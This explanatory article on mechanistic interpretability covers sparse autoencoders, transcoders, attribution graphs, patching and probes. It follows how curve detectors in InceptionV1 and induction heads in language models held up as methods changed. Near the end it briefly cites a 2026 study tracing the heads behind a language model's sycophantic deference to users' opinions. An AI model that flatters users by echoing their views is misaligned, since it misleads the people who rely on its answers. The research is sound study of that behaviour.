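# Induction heads, curve detectors and other interpretability results that survived changes of method

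## Interpretability methods and what can carry over between them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by describing the computations inside them. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using large amounts of data. Engineers choose the procedure but not the computation it produces, so researchers have to work out afterwards how a network recognises a dog or finishes a sentence.

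The tools for interpreting neural networks have changed several times since 2020. Early studies described single neurons in image classifiers and single attention heads in language models. Later ones break a network's internal states, or its weights, into thousands of learned pieces. Some early findings reappeared under the newer tools. The best known are curve detectors, which respond to curved edges in images, and induction heads, which help a language model continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Other findings reappeared in altered form. How much a reappearance matters depends on exactly what reappeared, which in turn depends on what each method treats as a part of a network.

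### The parts of a network

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. This literature usually uses the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation.

Many image classifiers consist mainly of convolutional layers. A neuron in such a layer has a small grid of weights, such as five by five, for each neuron in the layer before, and the network applies the same grid at every location in the image. A neuron that responds to vertical edges therefore does so wherever the edge lies. Activity at a given position in the grid excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined these grids in InceptionV1, a classifier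 of photographs, and argued that researchers can read meaningful algorithms from the weights. They called a set of features and the weights that link them a "circuit", a term the field still uses.

Language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it:

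final vector = embedding + sum of all attention outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

A last matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer writes available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it. The paper also points out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual coordinates of the residual stream therefore have no particular meaning, and researchers have to look for directions in it.

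The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token position separately. They multiply the position's vector by one matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions.

Only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each of which adds its own output to the residual stream. A head does two separable things. It first decides how much each position should draw on each earlier one, by computing a score:

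score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the position that receives information (the query), x_k is the residual stream at a position that might supply it (the key), and W_Q and W_K are matrices fixed in training. Models usually also divide by a constant. The expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x_q when x_k stays fixed and the other way round, so if one writes both vectors as sums of pieces, the score falls apart into a sum over pairs of pieces. A function called softmax then turns the scores for each query position into positive weights A(q, k) that add up to one. With these weights the head adds to position q the vector

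Σ_k A(q, k) W_O W_V x_k

The QK circuit, which includes the product W_QᵀW_K, determines where an attention head attends, and the OV circuit, which includes W_O W_V, determines what the head copies from there and what effect the copy has.

A flaw in very small models shows how separate the QK and OV circuits are. Elhage and colleagues studied heads that complete phrases such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". Since the OV circuit has no access to the query token, the same head must also raise the scores of the wrong phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

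The separation allows a technique that several later methods depend on. Researchers run the model once, record the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In a transformer without MLP layers, this makes the output a linear function of the input tokens, which is easy to trace. But it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

### Why neurons and heads lost favour as units

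Neurons were an obvious place to start because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but many proved hard to describe. Olah and colleagues found an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no subtle common property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like these, called polysemantic, make circuits hard to read because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

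*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes small networks trained to compress many artificial features into few dimensions and then recover them. A feature here is a direction or other unit of activation that a method treats as standing for one property of the input. With five features, two dimensions and inputs in which most features were present, a network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature occurred only rarely, networks stored more features than they had dimensions, along directions that were no longer perpendicular, which is called superposition. Superposition causes some interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but rare features are seldom active together and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise. If large models do the same, each feature spreads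 over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features.

Superposition may not fully explain why neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues tried to remove superposition by training models with very sparse activations, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The case against using neurons as units of analysis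 is therefore stronger than the case for any one explanation of why they are polysemantic.

Attention heads present a related difficulty because they are large components. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say they want smaller units because large components play many unrelated roles across the texts a model handles. So a head can look like a specialist on the prompts someone happened to study, even if it does other things elsewhere. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) therefore label heads by what they do on one prompt, and say they do not expect the labels to hold more widely.

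### What the later methods take as their units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

In this equation x is the activation vector, b a constant vector, dᵢ the fixed direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) the strength of that feature on the present input. An encoder computes the strengths as fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)ᵢ, which keeps them from going negative. Training minimises the error in reconstructing x plus a penalty on the total strength, so most features are zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, studying one with 4,096 most closely. The unit of analysis is now a direction that need not line up with any neuron. Training uses only the activations, not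 their effect on the output, so that effect can be used to check whether a feature does what its label suggests. Bricken and colleagues remained agnostic about whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

An SAE describes a state of the network at one place. It gives no general account of how an MLP layer turns the features before it into the features after it. A transcoder addresses this by imitating the layer. It reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a much wider set of units, few of them active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

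TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

and train it to minimise the squared difference between TC(x) and MLP(x), again with a penalty on total activation. Each feature now has an encoder vector, which determines what switches it on, and a decoder vector, which determines what it writes. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation changes with the input and the dot product does not. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate why this is useful with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence can show that it matters for some later feature, but leaves open whether English surnames would have done as well, or whether Polish ones always have this effect. The fixed dot products bear on every input at once.

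Attribution graphs put many such features together. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They substituted these for the model's own MLP layers to get a "replacement model", whose top prediction agreed with the original's on half of a varied set of test prompts in the best version for an 18-layer model. To study a particular prompt they add correction terms for the remaining errors and freeze the attention patterns, after which the outputs match exactly. The attribution graph is a map of how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on that prompt. Its nodes are active features, token embeddings, error terms and output logits. The weight of an edge from s to t is

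A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) the strength of the linear connection. A pruning step typically removes nine tenths of the nodes at the cost of about a fifth of the explained behaviour. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the simplified graph has three main paths, one from each remaining word. Each path leads through features for a first letter in its proper place, and the three meet in features that promote "DAG".

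An exact match in output does not guarantee a match in mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues changed feature activations in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The predictions were broadly right, with some deviations. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information the heads moved but not why the heads attended where they did. To explain that, Kamath and colleagues returned to the bilinear attention score. They wrote the residual stream at both positions as a sum of SAE features and multiplied out, which gives the contribution of each pair of query and key features to the score.

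Parameter decomposition takes its units from a model's weights instead of its activations. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one subcomponents, each the product of two vectors, and selects them so that only a few matter on any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) extended the method to a complete small language model.

### Ablation, patching and probes

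Researchers can test what a unit of any kind does by ablation, which means removing an internal quantity and recording the effect on the output. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning in the network.

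Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the activations, and insert them one at a time into the Colosseum run. If the score of "Paris" rises at the expense of "Rome", the patched part carries information about the landmark. The experiment can only detect information that differs between the two prompts, so patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence would instead identify parts that track the language.

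The direction of patching also matters. Noising inserts activations from an altered prompt into a normal run to test which parts the behaviour needs. Denoising inserts normal activations into the altered run to test which parts are enough to restore the behaviour. Path patching is more selective because the replaced activation reaches only one chosen later component, which separates direct influence from influence that passes through other components.

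A probe is a classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that it shows nothing more. In their example, a probe predicts from one layer whether a model will refuse a request, but an earlier layer might cause both the refusal and the pattern the probe detects. Ablation and patching support the stronger conclusion that changing part of a network changes its behaviour on the prompts tested, but they do not show that the mechanism is located only in that part.

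### Component, role and pattern

Retention means that something in an old account survives when a new method describes the same behaviour. What survives can be a component, a functional role or a causal-relational pattern. A component is a specific part of a network: a neuron, an attention head, a direction in activation space or a piece of a weight matrix. A functional role is what a part does, defined by what it responds to and what effect it has. A causal-relational pattern is how roles causally depend on one another, whichever components carry them out.

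The division follows an older one in philosophy of science. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) take from that literature the definition of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Components correspond to entities, roles to activities and patterns to organisation. Williams and colleagues also complain that researchers use "feature" both for an internal vehicle, such as a neuron, and for its content, such as a curve in the image. This ambiguity matters for retention because two studies that both report "a curve feature" may agree about the content but disagree completely about the vehicle.

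Suppose a small language model closes brackets correctly, so that after "f(a[0" it predicts "]" before ")". One team studies its attention heads and finds that head 5 in layer 3 attends to the most recent open bracket and copies its type forward. Neurons in layer 4 then raise the score of the matching closing bracket. Ablating head 5 makes the model worse at closing brackets. Some years later, a second team decomposes the same model's weights and finds a piece that spans heads 2, 5 and 7, each of which does part of the copying. The rest of head 5 handles quotation marks, so no piece matches head 5 exactly. Removing the shared piece destroys bracket matching but doesn't affect how the model handles quotation marks.

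The role has survived here, since something in layer 3 still responds to the latest open bracket and passes on its type. The component has not, because head 5 turns out to do only part of this job and to do other things as well. The pattern, in which an open bracket feeds a copying step that feeds an output step, has also survived, and it could have done so even if the roles had not. Suppose the second team had found that the model works out the required closing symbol at the open bracket, and that layer 3 copies this symbol instead of the bracket's type. Both teams would still describe a chain of preparation, transport and output, but they would disagree about what the first two steps do. A component can also survive when its role does not, if a head remains a sensible unit but later work finds that it does a different job.

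Losing a component is less damaging than it may sound. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition and would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On that view, we should expect different tools to find different parts. A researcher who wants to edit a model will still care a great deal about which weights produce a behavior, while structural realists, who hold that theories track relations better than things, would focus on the pattern of relations.

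### Why a change of method is informative, and how it misleads

Every interpretability method can produce findings that reflect the method rather than the network. The sparsity penalty in an SAE yields sparse features whether or not the network is organised that way, and Joshi and colleagues note that automatic interpretability scores can be high even for random structure. Ablation can push a network into internal states that no real input would produce. An attribution graph may describe the replacement model instead of the original. Repeating the same method can also give different results, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that single, unstable estimates of a circuit can lead to unjustified confidence in a mechanism.

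Changing the method is useful because these faults have different causes. There is no reason to expect an artefact of the SAE's sparsity penalty to appear when someone ablates whole heads, or an artefact of ablation to appear in the weights. If a component appears to have the same role under each method, a shared error is a less likely explanation.

A result that survives a change of method is less likely to be an artifact, but how much less likely depends on how different the methods are. SAEs and transcoders both represent activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, and attribution graphs commonly use transcoder features. Barez and colleagues list considerable evidence that some representations are not linear in this way, and all three methods would go wrong on those. The attribution graphs of 2025 also freeze attention patterns, as the 2021 work on small attention-only models did.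 Studies of a known circuit tend to reuse its prompts, so an effect caused by an oddity in the prompts will persist when the method changes.

Different methods also rely on researchers' judgement. Researchers name most features by looking at the inputs that activate them most, and Joshi and colleagues warn that people tend to project human concepts onto unfamiliar structure. Someone who already knows about induction heads will notice a partial likeness that a newcomer would miss. Researchers also naturally test new tools on well-known mechanisms, and they would probably adjust a tool that missed them before publishing it. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoder features with SAE features, they shuffled 50 of each and judged them without knowing which method had produced each one; 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features seemed interpretable. This blinding guards against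 favouring one method, but not against seeing familiar concepts in both.

Disagreement between methods needs equally careful interpretation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. With random words as the altered prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output leaves "Peace" corrupted. The results differ even though the circuit is the same and neither experiment contains a mistake. Real models also have backup heads, which take over part of a job when ablation removes the head that normally does it, making that head look less important than it is. A component that doesn't reappear under a new method may therefore have been an artefact, or the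 new method may be unable to detect it. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention whose outcome can be predicted from each method's findings, and criteria for when two descriptions count as the same.

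## Curve detectors: from single neurons to families of features

The ten best-studied curve detectors are neurons in mixed3b, a layer of InceptionV1, and each responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation. InceptionV1 was trained only to classify photographs, and the curve detectors emerged during that training.

The team that first described these neurons in detail, in 2020, wanted a test case for a dispute. Some researchers reported neurons that tracked nameable properties of images, such as eyes or cars, while others doubted that such reports meant much. Both sides accepted that neurons in the first layer often detect edges, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and mixed3b is close enough to the input for researchers to trace every chain of connections back to the pixels.

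### Ten neurons in InceptionV1

The team began with feature visualisation, in which an optimiser adjusts an image to make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result for the curve neurons was always a curve, even when the procedure rewarded variety. A polysemantic neuron would probably have produced several kinds of picture.

An image made to excite a neuron as much as possible can be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary photographs, so the team also sampled photographs across the full range of neuron 379's activations. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. The strongest responses came from curves like the one in the feature visualisation, weak responses from curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and the most negative values from curves more than 45 degrees away from the best orientation. Many of the top images showed clocks,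 so the team tested whether the neuron was detecting clocks by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight, and found that the contributions came from the curves. This method works because the neuron's value before the ReLU is a linear function of the previous layer.

One member of the team then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of the wrong orientation and images with no curve. Strong activations nearly always meant a curve, but weak activations, which are far more common, were less reliable. The team weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency to estimate its share of the neuron's average output, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and the analysis of contributions revealed faint curves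 that the labeller had missed. Still, the evidence that these neurons detect curves is stronger than the evidence that they detect only curves.

The clearest results concerned orientation. Each neuron's response peaked at one angle and fell off smoothly on either side, and as a curve rotated, one neuron stopped firing and another started. Computer-drawn curves, which gave finer control, drove some neurons to 24 standard deviations above their average activation, and colour made little difference. Sharp corners had a weaker effect, which grew as the team rounded them into arcs. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile.

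To compare the neurons, the team plotted radial tuning curves, which show the orientation of the stimulus as the direction from the centre and the activation as the distance from it. Each neuron appears as a petal. The ten petals cover most of the circle but leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team partly explained these gaps by a separate set of "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations and help to cover the missing ones. Unlike the ten neurons in mixed3b, curve neurons in the two preceding layers have "echoes", which are weaker responses to curves turned by 180 degrees.

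In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from line and edge detectors. An arc is roughly a chain of short line segments, each turned a little from the one before. A neuron will therefore respond to an arc if, at each position along the arc, it has positive weights for a line at the appropriate angle. The team then built a network by hand from the core ideas of this algorithm. Its neurons approximated those of InceptionV1 on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations.

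Rebuilding a mechanism is a demanding test, because a vague account of the algorithm would give no guidance on which weights to choose. A successful rebuild shows that the algorithm is enough to produce the orientation tuning, but InceptionV1's own neurons may still do other things that simple drawings don't reveal.

### A sparse autoencoder on the same layer

By 2024 many researchers had stopped using single neurons as their unit of analysis, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) re-examined the same network with SAEs. Gorton found that a version of InceptionV1 in a different software framework handled one normalisation step differently, which significantly changed its behaviour. The comparison required exactly the same model, so Gorton corrected this first.

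Mixed3b consists of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Earlier work had found the curve neurons concentrated in the branch with 5×5 filters, so Gorton trained an SAE on that branch alone. The SAE had eight dictionary features for each input dimension (an expansion factor of eight), and its training objective did not refer to curves. Gorton trained it on activations from ten positions in each photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most of a typical photograph, such as a plain background, produces small ones.

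Gorton then tested the features on drawn curves like those in the 2020 study. Some features responded very much like known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations at which no neuron had its peak. Both findings rest on response plots, not on a cosine or subspace measure of how close the directions are.

The new features are more informative than the reproduced neurons. An SAE could reproduce a neuron simply because that neuron is often strongly active, but a feature that fills a gap between the neurons' orientations has no single neuron to copy. The original team had said that the curve neurons together span all orientations. This was only roughly true of the ten neurons and is closer to being true of the SAE features, so the SAE features support the claim better than the original evidence did.

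Gorton also examined one of the double curve neurons, number 359. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose.

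This trend fits the idea that neuron 359 holds two features in superposition, but the penalty would encourage it even if the neuron didn't. Suppose a left-hand curve activates neuron 359 together with some neurons that ignore right-hand curves. The SAE can represent this with a double curve feature plus a feature for the other neurons, or with one left-curve feature that combines them. Gorton's penalty grows with the sum of the lengths of the features' contributions. If the two separate contributions are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 4, their lengths sum to 7, while the single combined contribution has length 5. A higher penalty therefore favours single-curve features.

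However, the combination works only because other neurons respond differently to the two curves, so the layer as a whole distinguishes them even though neuron 359 does not. Testing whether later layers use the distinction would require changing the left-curve feature alone and checking whether the downstream effects are confined to left-hand curves. Gorton called the paper a very early report and offered its cases as examples that seemed representative, not as a systematic survey.

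### Grouping features by symmetry

Up to this point, researchers had grouped curve detectors into a "family" by inspection. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorted neurons using feature visualisations, example images and connections to neighbouring layers, but researchers spent only a few minutes on many of them. Net Dissect, an automatic labelling method, had not settled the groupings either. It classed many mixed3b units that looked like curve detectors, or other familiar types, as weak matches for something else, often an object that so early a layer was unlikely to detect.

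*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) used a dictionary method to do the grouping. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several sets of activations at once, such as those of two layers. Gorton used mixed3b's activations for 32 versions of the same photograph, rotated to 16 angles with and without a mirror flip. The encoder receives only the activations from the original version, and the decoder predicts the activations for all 32 versions from the resulting feature strengths.

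Each feature's decoder vector therefore contains 32 blocks, one per version, which record how the layer's response changes as the image turns. Rotating a feature amounts to moving its blocks round in a circle, so Gorton could measure how similar features i and j are apart from their orientation:

S_ij = max over g of cos(d_i, g·d_j)

Here d_i and d_j are the decoder vectors and g runs over the 32 transformations. Two curve features that differ only by a rotation score highly, because some rearrangement of the blocks lines them up.

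When Gorton used this score to map the features, they formed clusters that largely matched the families proposed in 2020. The map from an ordinary SAE had blurrier boundaries, partly because Gorton drew it using plain cosine similarity, which doesn't count rotated copies as alike. The match with the 2020 families doesn't depend on this comparison.

The blocks also provide a check on labels that doesn't require recognising a curve in a picture. A curve feature's blocks match up again only after a full turn, while a line feature's blocks also match after half a turn, as expected, because a line looks the same upside down.

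### Many detectors or one continuous shape

A curve can have any orientation, so a family of curve detectors has no inherent size. As a curve rotates through a full turn, the activations in mixed3b change gradually and return to their starting values, tracing a closed loop in activation space. Interpretability researchers call a smooth, low-dimensional shape like this a manifold, and Gorton's crosscoder paper mentions earlier evidence that the curve features form one.

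An SAE is likely to divide a loop into slices, and a larger dictionary can make those slices finer. Suppose the loop is a flat circle of radius r and the SAE uses one direction at a time. For a point at an angle δ from the nearest direction, the smallest possible error is r sin δ. With n evenly spaced directions, the largest error is r sin(180°/n), which is 31% of the radius for 10 directions and 9% for 36. The number of slices depends on the dictionary and its penalty, even when the circle stays the same.

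*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a manifold. In compact capture, the same few directions are active everywhere on the manifold and serve as coordinates for it. In shattering, each region has its own directions, with hardly any overlap between regions. In dilution, many directions overlap and no small group of them accounts for the whole. On artificial data containing shapes such as circles and spheres, the outcome depended on how many features the SAE could use at once. A very small number led to shattering, about four gave the best capture, and larger numbers led to dilution.

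Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of its own research, gives an example from a manifold for temperature. One feature, labelled as cold weather, fires at one end, and another, labelled as extreme heat, fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the two features lie on the same temperature scale.

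Manifolds also make dictionaries harder to compare. Many different sets of slices describe the same shape about equally well, so two SAEs trained from different random starting values can learn different features without either being wrong. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the instability researchers have reported in SAE features.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, applied the idea to InceptionV1's curve detectors. Their method gives each feature a block of several directions instead of one:

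x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

D_g is a fixed set of directions, and z_g lists the activation's coordinates along them. Training limits the number of active blocks but not the coordinates inside a block, so it no longer rewards splitting a loop into pieces. One block with 16 directions was active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop, while individual neurons and SAE features each covered a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of SAE features is an artefact of the SAE and not a property of the network.

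The word "artefact" may be too strong. An SAE tends to find slices because its objective rewards them, but a block method can find a whole loop only because its blocks have enough dimensions to represent one. Still, the result shows that a single low-dimensional region is enough to describe the family. Training could have spread the orientations over several blocks instead.

Fel and colleagues then broke the loop into periodic components. About 59% of the variation repeats once per full turn, 18% repeats twice and 12% three times. The component that repeats twice has the same value for curves 180 degrees apart, and they use it to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees. To check that the smaller components were not noise, they gave the same block an input with only the once-per-turn component and a matching amount of random noise. The twice- and three-times-per-turn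 components then each made up about 0.04% of the variation.

That test rules out noise but not a simpler explanation. A row of separate neurons with narrow, bump-shaped tuning would also produce components that repeat two or three times per turn, because a single slow wave can't form a narrow bump. The two descriptions may be compatible at this level, since the responses of ten overlapping detectors trace a loop, and measuring a loop along ten axes yields ten detectors.

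The descriptions have different implications for what later layers do. If those layers use position on the loop, moving an activation smoothly along it should change their responses smoothly, including at angles where no neuron peaks. Fel and colleagues have purely statistical evidence for InceptionV1 and did not try this experiment on it. They did intervene in SDXL, an image generator, where moving within one block changed the pretzels it drew. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations from the region for Wednesday to the region for Thursday, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly. These experiments make it plausible that networks use such shapes, but they don't test the curve loop.

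### Curve detectors in vision transformers

Curve detectors also turn up outside convolutional networks such as InceptionV1, including in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. When they rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, they found the features easier to interpret at every layer, and 16 people from outside the field agreed.

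The second layer of one model had features that each responded to curves at a specific angle. Radial tuning curves in the style of the 2020 study showed that the features together covered the full circle.

Kim and colleagues also asked how the network builds such a feature. They estimated the influence of an earlier feature u on a target m by way of a later feature d:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u₀)

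In this formula, u₀ is the median activation of u across the dataset. The target was the activation of a layer 3 feature for the upper half of a curve. The largest contributions ran from colour contrast in layer 0 to a line detector in layer 1, then to a curve detector in layer 2. The line and curve detectors together fed the layer 3 feature. Kim and colleagues note the resemblance to InceptionV1, where contrast detectors also feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors.

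The resemblance is real but fairly coarse. It comes from one example circuit, and the formula only approximates the effect of an intervention. To keep the graph small, Kim and colleagues also averaged each feature's activation over all patches, which discards its position in the image. In InceptionV1, lines form a curve because of how they are arranged. The two networks therefore share an order of stages, but almost any system that detects curves from pixels might have the same order, and we don't yet know whether they share the algorithm.

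### What carried over

The functional role has survived best. Neurons, SAE features, the single block and the transformer features all respond to curved edges according to the edge's orientation. Most of these results rely on the same kind of radial plot, so they are not fully independent, and a peculiarity of drawn curves could affect several at once. The original work on photographs reduces this concern, as does the group crosscoder, which learned its curve features from rotated photographs.

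Later methods also found the family and made it more complete, but they did not always divide it into the same units. Some SAE features closely match particular neurons, so those neurons were reasonable units, but neuron 359 was not. The count went from ten neurons to a larger set of features and then to one block, although the network never changed. It is therefore safer to say that mixed3b represents the orientation of curves than that it contains ten curve detectors, or any other number.

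The causal-relational pattern is the least tested part of the account. *Curve Circuits* explained how line detectors produce the ten neurons. Gorton's SAE study did not examine how earlier layers produce the features in the gaps or how later layers use them, and the block study did not examine either question for the loop. The weights needed to study how earlier layers produce the gap features are available. Each SAE feature combines several neurons, so a weighted sum of those neurons' incoming weights shows roughly what drives it. If that sum showed the same chain of lines, rotated to the missing orientation, the 2021 algorithm would extend to the whole family. If the gap features instead combined leftovers from double curve neurons, members of the family would play the same role through different mechanisms.

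## Induction heads: from attention patterns to interactions between features

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head raises the score of B as the next token when A appears again. The usual shorthand is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Unlike the curve detectors of a single layer, induction needs at least two heads in different layers, so a new method can also be used to confirm or revise the account of how the heads work together.

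### The two-step circuit

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, a text that mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and ends in the next sentence with a second "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally". To produce this answer, an induction head has to attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" because "Sally" follows the first "Aunt". No head can do this on its own, because its attention score depends only on the residual stream at the two positions, and the embedding at "Sally" carries no information about the neighbouring words.

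The team that discovered induction heads in 2021, in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, found that an earlier head supplies the missing information. This previous-token head attends from each token mainly to the one before it and copies that token's content forward. The position of "Sally" thereby receives a mark that means, in effect, "follows Aunt". Let e(t) be the embedding of token t, and let M be the matrix W_O W_V of the previous-token head. The residual stream at "Sally" is then roughly e(Sally) + M e(Aunt), and the later head's score from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" is

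e(Aunt)ᵀ W_QᵀW_K e(Sally) + e(Aunt)ᵀ W_QᵀW_K M e(Aunt)

The first term compares the current token with "Sally" and matters little for induction. The second compares the current token with the token before "Sally". If the product W_QᵀW_K M gives large values whenever those two tokens are identical, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". Its OV circuit then copies that token by raising its logit. If the text contains no earlier match, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

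If this account is right, an induction head's matching and copying matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues, because a matrix that matches or copies each token to itself stretches directions without reversing them. In the two-layer model, both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head. The team had first noticed these heads because they drew heavily on the previous-token head. The test isn't circular, because heavy use of an earlier head doesn't by itself make the eigenvalues positive.

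*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-2. The earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The final attention pattern is the same as in the first mechanism, but the earlier head does the matching. Two models can therefore have heads that serve the same function but depend on different causal relations.

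### Scoring the heads

Reading weights directly is much harder in large models with MLP layers, so researchers identify induction heads by their behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines them by two properties, prefix matching and copying, on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. In prefix matching, the head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed it the first time. In copying, the head's output increases the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens matter because in an ordinary sentence, a head could succeed by attending to words that plausibly come next.

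If r₁ … rₙ is the first run of random tokens and r′₁ … r′ₙ the repeat, the prefix-matching score is the average attention from each repeated token to the successor of its first copy:

prefix-matching score = average over i of A(r′ᵢ, rᵢ₊₁)

Researchers measure copying either from the head's effect on the logits during such a run or from the weights. The weight-based version, which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also uses, takes the matrix W_U W_O W_V W_E, which leads from a token's embedding through the head to the logits, and computes

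copying score = Σ λ / Σ |λ|

where the λ are the eigenvalues of that matrix. A perfect copying head scores 1.

Both scores vary continuously, so the number of induction heads in a model depends on the threshold chosen. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used prefix matching alone and reported that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B (roughly 30) scored at least 0.3, with a maximum of 0.98. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted only heads in the top 5% on both scores and found seven in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would meet that criterion by chance (1,024 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.6). The scores are still useful as a control, and the 2026 paper used them to rule out that ten heads linked to a model's deference to users' opinions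 were merely induction heads.

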